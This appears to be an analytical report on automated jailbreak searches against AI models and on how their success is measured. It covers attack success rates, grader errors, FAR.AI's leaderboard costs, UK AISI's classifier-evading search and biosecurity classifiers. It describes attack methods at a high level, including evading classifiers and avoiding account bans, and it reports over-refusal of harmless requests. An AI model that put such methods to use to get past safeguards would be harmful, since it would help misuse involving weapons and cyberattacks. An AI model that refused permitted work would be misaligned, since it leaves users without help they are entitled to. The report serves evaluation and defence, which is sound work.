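In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Nature Communications, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver had four reasoning models attack nine target models and reported an overall success rate of 97.14%. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B. The study does not report any separate classifiers in front of the targets, and mentions filtering outputs with other models only as a possible defence.

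The 97.14% is the share of harmful requests (68 of 70) for which at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm rating. It is higher than the rate for any individual target, which ranged, across all four attackers, from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The study is good evidence that a language model can run a jailbreak search by itself, and that some models' refusals did little to stop one. It doesn't estimate how well such a search would work against a dedicated biology or cybersecurity classifier.

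OpenAI reports results for GPT-5.6 separately from those for its monitoring system. On a set of severe biology requests, the largest model, Sol, avoided unsafe answers 94.3% of the time without help from classifiers. On different test sets, the monitoring system detected 94.8% of dangerous biology cases but only 80.6% of dangerous cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose hard and borderline cases for the monitoring tests, so these detection rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

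If both biology figures applied to the same requests and the two layers failed independently, 5.7% of requests would get past the model and 5.2% of those would also get past the monitor, or about 0.3% of all requests. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

But the 0.3% rate would apply to requests that nobody had selected, whereas a search keeps whatever gets through. If one input in 300 passed, a program that tried 1,000 independent inputs would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that did. Most of the inputs found this way would be narrow jailbreaks. The product of the two failure rates is therefore a better guide to accidental failures than to protection against a persistent search.

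### Developers' own searches

Developers run automated searches on their own systems before release, with full access to the internals and no risk of losing their accounts. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 AI processor, looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That is about a month of work for 1,000 A100s. Renting them at an assumed $1.50 an hour each would cost just over $1 million, which most individuals could not afford but a government or a large criminal group could.

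OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. An attack counted as successful only if the model completed the task without any safeguard stopping it.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
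| Best jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so developers can't assume that a jailbroken model will give worse answers. In Anthropic's earlier tests, by contrast, attacks on Claude Opus 4 made its answers to science questions much worse.

The 10.0% in the third row is still a concern because the jailbreak sometimes held up through a long task, which is what OpenAI most wants to prevent in cybersecurity. The company worries less about jailbreaks for single tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, so the original safeguards let through about 12% of what it could otherwise do. If a task took 200 steps and each step had the same independent chance of getting past the safeguards, that chance would have to be about 99% to give this result. In reality, the safeguards probably stopped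 some tasks early and missed others completely.

The 0% applies to one attack that the developer already knew about and had worked to stop. It shows that the repair worked on that attack, but gives little information about the next one. UK AISI, with its additional access, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, and UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. A lot of computing time is weak evidence that a search has found most weaknesses, because a program can spend many hours on variations of one idea while a skilled tester tries a different one.

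Developers also use automated attackers to train the model. OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, improves by competing against other models in training. According to OpenAI, it is particularly strong at prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a message or document to make the model ignore its original ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra, the company's flagship model, against such attacks. In tests with instructions hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The training method is similar for attempts to get a model to help with a weapon, though that is a different problem from prompt injection.

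A model trained against one attacker may have learned to resist only that attacker's methods. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training data. In separate tests, Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that were new to it and adjusted their approach during a conversation. That result is better evidence of general robustness than a high score against a familiar attacker, although OpenAI chose both the attackers and the tests.

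OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this gap may come from the choice of prompts, since according to the system card, the prompts in its fixed tests came from attacks on earlier models, which would be expected to score lower on them. The card's jailbreak tests also exclude the production classifiers. A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement for one layer, but it leaves about one request in twelve for the classifiers to catch.

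Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also repeated the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new searches with its latest attacking models. The repeat tests are necessary because a new model may respond to an old attack differently from its predecessor. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI committed to running automated searches continuously after release.

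## How attack success is measured

Researchers usually report the results of a jailbreak search as a single number, the attack success rate. This rate depends heavily on how many tries the attack got and how strictly the grader judged the answers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published claims about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on comparing rates that measure different things.

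### Attempts, requests and repeated tries

Suppose a tester sends 100 dangerous requests to a model ten times each and gets 20 dangerous answers, spread over 15 of the requests. The tester could report either of two rates:

- The success rate per attempt is the number of dangerous answers divided by the number of attempts, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
- The success rate per request is the number of requests that got a dangerous answer divided by the number of requests, here 15 out of 100, or 15%.

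A success rate per request means little without the number of tries allowed for each request. If one success in k tries is enough, the result is a best-of-k rate, so the 15% is a best-of-ten rate. Most published rates are per request, although the name "attack success rate" suggests that they are per attack. The 97.14% that Hagendorff and colleagues reported is in effect a best-of-36 rate, because four attackers each tried nine targets.

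Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.2%, the chance grows as follows:

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 347 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

A tester who stopped after ten attempts would probably fail every time and might call the model safe, even though a program that made 1,000 attempts would probably succeed at least once.

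The formula assumes that p stays the same and that attempts are independent. A search that learns from its failures raises p, so it succeeds sooner. But some requests may never succeed, however often the program repeats them.

An average success rate can hide differences between requests. Suppose models A and B both give dangerous answers to 1% of attempts on the same 100 requests. Model A has a 1% chance of answering each request on each attempt, while model B always answers one request and never answers the other 99. After 392 attempts at each request, model A will have answered about 98 of them at least once, and model B will still have answered only one.

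Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new attack had a reported success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%. The new attack had 392 tries at each request and the older one had a single try, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

The same researchers sent 160 requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 50 times each without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study of the model, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but much of the jailbreak's apparent effect may have come from asking 50 times.

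Rankings of attacks can also change with the number of tries allowed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on a small open model, and one led by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both attacks to five answers per request, the former leader fell 50 points behind. They had also changed how it searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

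Most attacks come in many variants, even when the number of tries is fixed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the success rate for one variant is incomplete without information about how the others performed.

### Three bars for a universal jailbreak

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that works consistently. Testers have to decide what "consistently" means before they can count such jailbreaks.

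FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit, requires an attack to succeed on at least three quarters of the requests in one domain (54 out of 72 in its tests). For its newer classifiers, Anthropic required answers to all eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. UK AISI has tested jailbreaks on questions not used in the search, marked the answers against a rubric (a list of the points a good answer would contain) and reported the scores.

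A jailbreak can meet one of these standards and fail another. If it has a 75% chance of success on each question, independently of the others, it gets through all eight of Anthropic's questions on the first try only about 10% of the time. It would need a chance of about 92% per question to get through all eight half the time. However, an attacker who works on eight known questions for weeks may produce a jailbreak that works on little else. UK AISI guards against this by using questions the attacker hasn't seen. Its scores are harder to convert into a pass or fail, since an average of 50% could mean half the points on every question, or full marks on half of them and none on the rest.

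*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes a step-by-step plan for such evaluations, but developers and testers still choose their own pass marks.

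### How automated graders err

A large test produces more answers than people can read, so a program has to grade them. The simplest programs look for phrases typical of refusals and count every answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues used this method on a translation-based attack and got a success rate of 96.0%. When a language model graded the answers for specific and convincing help, the rate was 2.7%. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

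Graders that look for refusals have become less reliable as models have changed. OpenAI now trains its models to give a safe, general reply to many dangerous requests instead of a flat refusal. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this has badly broken the older way of scoring, because such graders count a safety lecture as a jailbreak.

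A language model with a detailed rubric is a better grader, but it also makes mistakes. If a is the true success rate, d is the share of real successes that the grader detects and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured rate = d · a + f · (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a grader can make two equally safe models look different. Suppose half the attacks on each model truly succeed, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. On model A, it detects 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On model B, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. Model B looks less safe only because the grader makes different errors on its answers. Publishing the grader's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this, so the researchers recommend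 reporting its errors separately for each model and each attack.

False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. A grader that wrongly passes 2.3% of failed attempts has a 69% chance of passing at least one of 50 harmless answers to the same request, if its errors are independent. A best-of-50 success rate can therefore be mostly grader error.

Attack success rates can be inflated when some of the test requests aren't harmful, because a model's helpful answers to them count as successful attacks. In the set of 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, one request was for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of ten requests about politics to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

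### Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

A grader can confirm that an answer is detailed and on topic, but often can't tell whether it is correct. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), from a group at ETH Zurich, measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. The researchers needed answers they could check, so they took models set up to refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, and jailbroke them. The jailbreak tax is the share of its usual accuracy that a model loses. A model that normally gets 80% of the problems right but only 40% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 50%.

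The largest jailbreak tax, meaning the proportional drop in a model's accuracy when it answers under a jailbreak, was 91%. Attacks with a high success rate did not clearly have a lower tax, so neither measure can replace the other. The tax was no lower for more capable models than for weaker ones.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a later paper by Anthropic researchers, found instead that the jailbreak tax had nearly disappeared in newer models, according to Gleave. Developers' own results fit that trend, although the attacks and tasks differed. Expressed as a tax, the losses were 56% and 34% for Claude Opus 4 and less than 1% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

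A correct answer adds less to an attacker's capability if they could have got the same help elsewhere. In a draft rating scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, this capability gain is the most important part of a jailbreak's severity, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by FAR.AI in July, compares the safeguards on four companies' flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers used the same requests, attacks and graders for all four models, which they reached through the companies' ordinary paid interfaces. They therefore tested each system as a whole, including any classifiers, and could not tell which layer had stopped an attack.

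The team wrote 360 dangerous requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half of the requests state a harmful purpose. The other half are technical questions with no stated purpose. Outside experts reviewed these questions to remove any with an innocent reading. The experts agreed less about the chemistry and explosives questions, where dangerous and industrial knowledge overlap more.

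The team collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer designed another 500. Every attack was static, meaning the team never adjusted it in response to a model's answers.

Running 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 trials per model, so the team narrowed down the attacks in stages. They first tested each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it only in domains where it succeeded on at least four. They then tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again requiring success on at least half. Attacks that passed were tested on all 72 requests in the domain and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least 75%. This screening rejects very few universal attacks, since one with a true success rate of exactly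 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage and would almost always pass the second.

The results fall into two clear groups.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Total | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
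| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

An attack counts in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several domains. But the expert did not find new kinds of weakness. Both sets of attacks did best in nearly the same domains. Many of the 448 attacks share building blocks, so Grok 4.5 has far fewer than 448 separate faults to repair.

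The predecessors Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. F5 (2026), a security vendor, also ranked Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest on its own index. This is weak support because vendors choose their own tests.

FAR.AI used a language model to score every answer on whether it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful points on a rubric. Red team members checked the scoring by marking 600 answers by hand. The automated graders had wrongly passed only 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If they missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore probably too low.

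In biology the graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even an attack that worked on every request would score only about 67% and fall short of the bar for a universal jailbreak. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grader error can't fully explain that result, because ten of the expert's attacks did clear the bar in biology on the older Grok 4.3. None did on Grok 4.5, which suggests a real improvement. Gleave's explanation is that developers worked on biology before other fields and that the line between dangerous and harmless requests is clearer there than in chemistry. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the graders missed 11%.

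Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The human markers also read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models by those companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no jailbreaks.

The leaderboard counts only failures to block, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Fable 5 has an unusually wide safety margin, which probably helped it. Gleave recalls asking it how sake is fermented and being switched to a weaker model because the question was about biology. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for national security risks, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one so that it can publish a score for wrongful refusals next to the score for risk. Adding a wrongful refusal score to FAR.AI's leaderboard would let readers see how much of a model's robustness came from refusing too much.

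### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing its spending on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it.

Timm and colleagues therefore made another cost estimate, for an attacker who tries one combination at a time. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests, runs the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves universal. The larger test is needed because a few lucky answers can make a mediocre jailbreak look reliable. With 103 requests, the attacker has only a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a jailbreak that works 75% of the time, and an 80% chance of recognising one that works 85% of the time. The estimate also corrects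 for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea tend to fail together and are harder to find than ten different ideas. The estimated cost per domain, excluding biology, is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The $14,200 figure comes from the same estimate but is a lower bound. The researchers had no successes to count, so they used the largest number reasonably compatible with finding none. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same figure in biology. The figure mainly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did, and more testing without a success would have raised it. It does not mean that anyone with $15,000 could buy a jailbreak for Fable 5, or that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally strong.

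FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares the $58 with the $14,000 and describes the gap as more than a hundredfold, but the two figures come from different calculations. With the one-at-a-time estimate for all the models, the gap is at least 69-fold to 139-fold for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at least 24-fold to 46-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These gaps are still very large, and the models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions the researchers tried.

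The ranking of the domains by cost is less stable. The launch post lists cybersecurity as Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, at $24, but under the one-at-a-time estimate it is the most expensive of the four domains where random search succeeded. All of these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the cost of building them.

### What zero successes show

None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share p of all the attacks in the pool were universal, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a result of zero would have been quite unlikely if the true share were any higher. When no trial succeeds, the upper limit with 95% confidence is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three.

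The 0.3% limit is low enough to distinguish the models. The random search succeeded with 1.8% of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 1.1%.

If 0.3% of a pool of 100 million combinations worked, an attacker would have 300,000 jailbreaks to find. The test can't distinguish a model with that many from one with none. Even if the share were 0.1%, a program drawing at random would find a jailbreak after 1,000 attacks on average.

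The rule also applies only to random draws from this pool. It would give a limit of 0.6% for the 500 expert attacks, but they were not a random sample, so their failure shows only that one experienced person's choices did not work. The zeros also count only universal jailbreaks. An attack that succeeded on half of the requests in a domain would not appear in the table, although in cybersecurity a single answer might be enough to do damage.

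FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to a model's answers, because searching for them separately for every model would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with no failures on the leaderboard, though it had more access than FAR.AI. Gleave himself estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The leaderboard is good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked protections that their competitors had, but much weaker evidence of how long those competitors would hold out against a skilled attacker.

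### The Minimal Standard and later updates

Along with the results, FAR.AI published a pass mark called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily found attack of the kinds in FAR.AI's collection can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short. FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard with defences that others have already published and deployed, and so attributes failure to a lack of effort rather than missing science. Passing doesn't certify that a model is secure.

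For developers who fail, Timm and colleagues recommend layered monitoring of requests, reasoning, activations and answers, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. They also recommend testing attacks in combination, since a model that resists each one alone may fail against several together. The strongest safeguards in the test took more than a year of such work, so a company that starts late can't expect to catch up within weeks.

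The launch post suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which seems reasonable as a minimum. However, a pass would show little about other attacks if developers trained their models specifically on FAR.AI's building blocks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

Before publication, FAR.AI sent the companies a full version of the report so that they could correct errors and repair weaknesses. Gleave says developers react very differently to such findings. One company has told FAR.AI that a universal jailbreak it considered severe was not on the company's roadmap, while another treated the same kind of output as an emergency. He did not name the companies.

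FAR.AI says it will test new flagship models as they appear and add more checks on how capable jailbroken models are. Gleave also promised a section on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He said the first version left them out while FAR.AI worked out a fair standard for them.

Google and SpaceXAI have since released newer models, and the July results can't be carried over to them. Some appear in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 public benchmarks that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched in December. Gray Swan also runs private tests for AI developers, but says it funds the public ones itself and controls what it publishes. For prompt injection, the tracker reports how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds (a best-of-15 rate). iAfrica's *New Independent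 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally strong, the rates per attack would be about 0.16% and 17%. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken when an attacker persists.

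## Results in biosecurity

Biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend most heavily, so it is a hard test for automated search. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 post from the British government's AI testing body, reports that a fully automated search with black-box access produced universal jailbreaks against two deployed classifier systems. One was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, in which people had found only one universal jailbreak during 3,700 hours of public attacks. The other was OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

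Anthropic knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had beaten its classifiers. OpenAI knew of none that had beaten its own classifiers without starting from human-written attacks.

### What the search achieved

The scores below are UK AISI's rubric marks for answers to biological misuse questions that the search had not used.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
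|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Cost of the search | about $330 | about $210 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |

The jailbreak raised the average score against Anthropic's system from 0% to 25.5%, a smaller rise than in the OpenAI result. That figure understates how far the classifiers had failed, because the average rose to 68% and the best-of-50 score to 80.4% when the testers added basic prompting strategies. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the bar for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty.

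The best-of-50 figures matter most for attackers who can ask 50 times and pick out the best reply, because they have the rubric or enough training to recognise a good answer. The average is a better guide to what a novice would get, since a novice can't tell which reply is best.

The searches cost between 0.03 and 0.05 cents per query, so the expense would deter almost nobody. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. At one query a second, searches of this size would take about eight or nine days. In Anthropic's later bounty programme, attackers of the rebuilt first-generation system sent a total of 695,000 queries, about as many as one of these searches. A developer is more likely to notice that much traffic, which is why AISI recommends batch-level monitoring. AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough to stop the method, because the search can learn from each classifier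 decision.

### The limits of the result

UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. The $330 figure excludes this work, just as FAR.AI's dollar figures exclude the cost of building its tools. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and smaller query budgets, and the result doesn't show that such attackers could now get through. But if someone published a working version of the tool, attackers would no longer need to develop their own. UK AISI withheld its code, its attack strings and some details of the algorithm to make that less likely.

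The accounts used for the search were also exempt from enforcement. According to AISI, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. An attacker would therefore need many accounts or a way to avoid attention, and the test did not measure how hard either would be.

The automated search targeted only the classifier. The testers used a separate jailbreak, which a person had found, to get past the main model's refusals. The institute says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, so the search did the harder part.

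The OpenAI result concerns only the check on the user's request. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6 gives some idea of what checking the answer adds. On a deliberately hard set of biology cases, its monitor caught 87.7% of dangerous prompts, 89.7% of dangerous answers and 94.8% of cases overall. If these figures describe the same cases, adding the check on answers cut the misses from 12.3% to 5.2%. Two checks that failed independently would have missed only about 1.3%, so the two seem to miss many of the same cases.

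### Later systems

UK AISI gave both companies its results before publication. Both have since developed defences against this method, and AISI said it was working with them on further tests. Its blog lists no retest on a later system between February and late October 2026. AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports only AISI's cybersecurity findings. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the defences work in biology.

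OpenAI has meanwhile strengthened the main model's own safeguards, which the testers got past by hand. In OpenAI's tests without classifiers, GPT-6 Astra gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of severe biology requests, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate on dual-use requests fell from 8.9% to 3.0%, but wrongful refusals of harmless biology requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. If the improvement holds up under attack, an attacker would need a better jailbreak for the main model as well as one for the classifier. Some of the test prompts came from red teaming, but the set was fixed, so the prompts did not adapt to Astra's answers.

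Any single test result also goes out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a public tracker of how often models refuse dangerous biology requests. The scores change from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards.

### The time needed to break biological safeguards

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI compares how long its human experts took to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. On the second, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks performed about equally well.

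The ratio is about 40 to 1, and a UK government announcement described it as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is a little too strong, because the institute does not name the systems or say that one company made both, so some of the difference may be between developers rather than generations. The 10 minutes was also the time taken to exploit a known vulnerability that nobody had fixed. Fixing it would have raised the time for the first system too, perhaps by a lot, without any advance in classifier design.

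Differences between topics are nearly as large. Davies reports that, on a single model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. AISI attributes such gaps to some monitors covering only one kind of misuse, and to topics with fewer innocent uses being easier to block without frustrating legitimate users.

Greater capability alone does not make a model much safer. The institute used data from a public attack competition covering many kinds of harmful request to compare models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort developers put into their defences, which fits the uneven results across topics.

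The times come from experts who often had more access than ordinary users. For tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, its internal policy on biological misuse, the safety monitor's reasoning and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that testers could examine others separately. The times are therefore cautious estimates, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

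But a system that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take less time once attackers learn which ideas work. The February search also makes expert hours a less complete measure, because an attacker with a working tool may need little expert time for each new system. The number of queries the tool needs and the chance of being caught then become more important.

UK AISI has not announced a second trends report, so its public comparison over time consists of two systems, both from 2024 or 2025. It had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. The comparison supports the claim that some companies made their biology safeguards much harder to attack during that period, but two systems are too few to estimate a rate of progress or project it forward.

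Open-weight models had improved less. Anyone running one can cheaply remove its trained refusals as well as the classifier, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the data before training. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but that the effect might not last if someone trained the models further.

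The institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can still delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

### BioSafe-Guard, a classifier for biology

Most classifiers learn to judge language, but some dangerous biological output takes other forms, such as protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a model can write as a string of letters. A reader without specialist tools can't tell whether the string describes a toxin, a harmless protein or a protein that couldn't exist.

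In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 631 toxin-design requests to each of 32 language models. They used software to estimate whether each sequence resembled a real protein and whether it was likely to be toxic. The share of requests that led to a sequence passing every check ranged from 0% to 50.7% across the models, with a median of 11.4%. When the researchers asked language models to pick out these sequences, the best model recognised only 17.5%.

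Refusal rates were a poor guide to this risk. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet about 24% of requests to each produced a sequence that passed. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored zero because they refused every request, but some models that refused nothing also scored close to zero because they couldn't write a plausible protein. A low score can therefore mean that a model is safe or only that it is bad at biology. In the second case, a more capable successor with the same safeguards could score much higher.

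Running the biological software on every answer would take too much computation for a live service. Quan and colleagues instead built BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier that reads only the user's request. They started from a language model trained on biomedical papers and trained it further on 300 toxin-design requests and 300 harmless protein-design requests. None of these appeared in the 631 test requests.

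The table shows results for the target model that had the highest risk score without protection. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are general-purpose guard models. The plain classifier had the same training examples as BioSafe-Guard but started from a model without biomedical training.

| Defence | Toxin requests refused | Requests yielding a sequence that passed | Harmless protein requests refused | Biology exam accuracy |
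|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 50.7% | 1.8% | 94.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 28.2% | 40.3% | 9.3% | 94.0% |
| Llama Guard | 85.1% | 7.4% | 11.3% | 94.0% |
| Plain classifier | 97.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 55.5% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 93.2% |

BioSafe-Guard missed seven of the 631 requests. It blocked three of the 300 harmless ones, while Llama Guard blocked 34 and ShieldGemma 28. Three in 300 is compatible with a true rate of wrongly blocking harmless requests anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. BioSafe-Guard lowered accuracy on the biology exam by 0.8 percentage points for each of the three target models in the comparison.

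The plain classifier blocked slightly fewer harmless protein requests than BioSafe-Guard did. But it lowered the target model's exam score by 38.5 points, presumably because it blocked about four in ten of the questions that the model would have answered correctly. The harmless protein requests resembled its training examples, so they didn't reveal the problem. A developer who measures false positives only on that kind of request could release a classifier that blocks many of the ordinary questions biology students ask.

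The comparison with the general guards slightly favours BioSafe-Guard, because it had trained on requests much like those in the test. Still, the results show that a few hundred specialised examples and a suitable starting model can make a large difference. The experiment didn't include the dedicated biology classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it doesn't show how BioSafe-Guard compares with them.

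BioSafe-Guard's detection rate fell from 98.9% to 92.0% when requests concealed their intent, which means it missed about seven times as many. The classifier did better when the researchers spread a request over several messages, catching 97.8% by the third message.

The models' own refusals were easier to bypass. GPT-5 had refused 97.5% of the original requests, but 52.0% of a set of 50 reworded requests produced a sequence that passed every check (95% confidence interval 38.5% to 65.2%). Quan and colleagues conclude that filtering requests is not enough by itself. A developer might get more protection by also running a specialised sequence check on only the few answers that contain a sequence.

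### From a jailbreak to real harm

Quan and colleagues' risk score is a software prediction. Passing the checks doesn't establish that anyone could produce the protein, that it would fold correctly in a living organism or that it would poison anybody. The researchers did no laboratory work, to avoid creating sequences known to be harmful. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a specialised red-teaming model jailbroke open-weight and proprietary models, with success rates at or near 100% for several, and that laboratory work confirmed that selected designs could be produced.

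UK AISI's scores measure whether an answer contains the expected technical details, but not capability gain. In its trends report, AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

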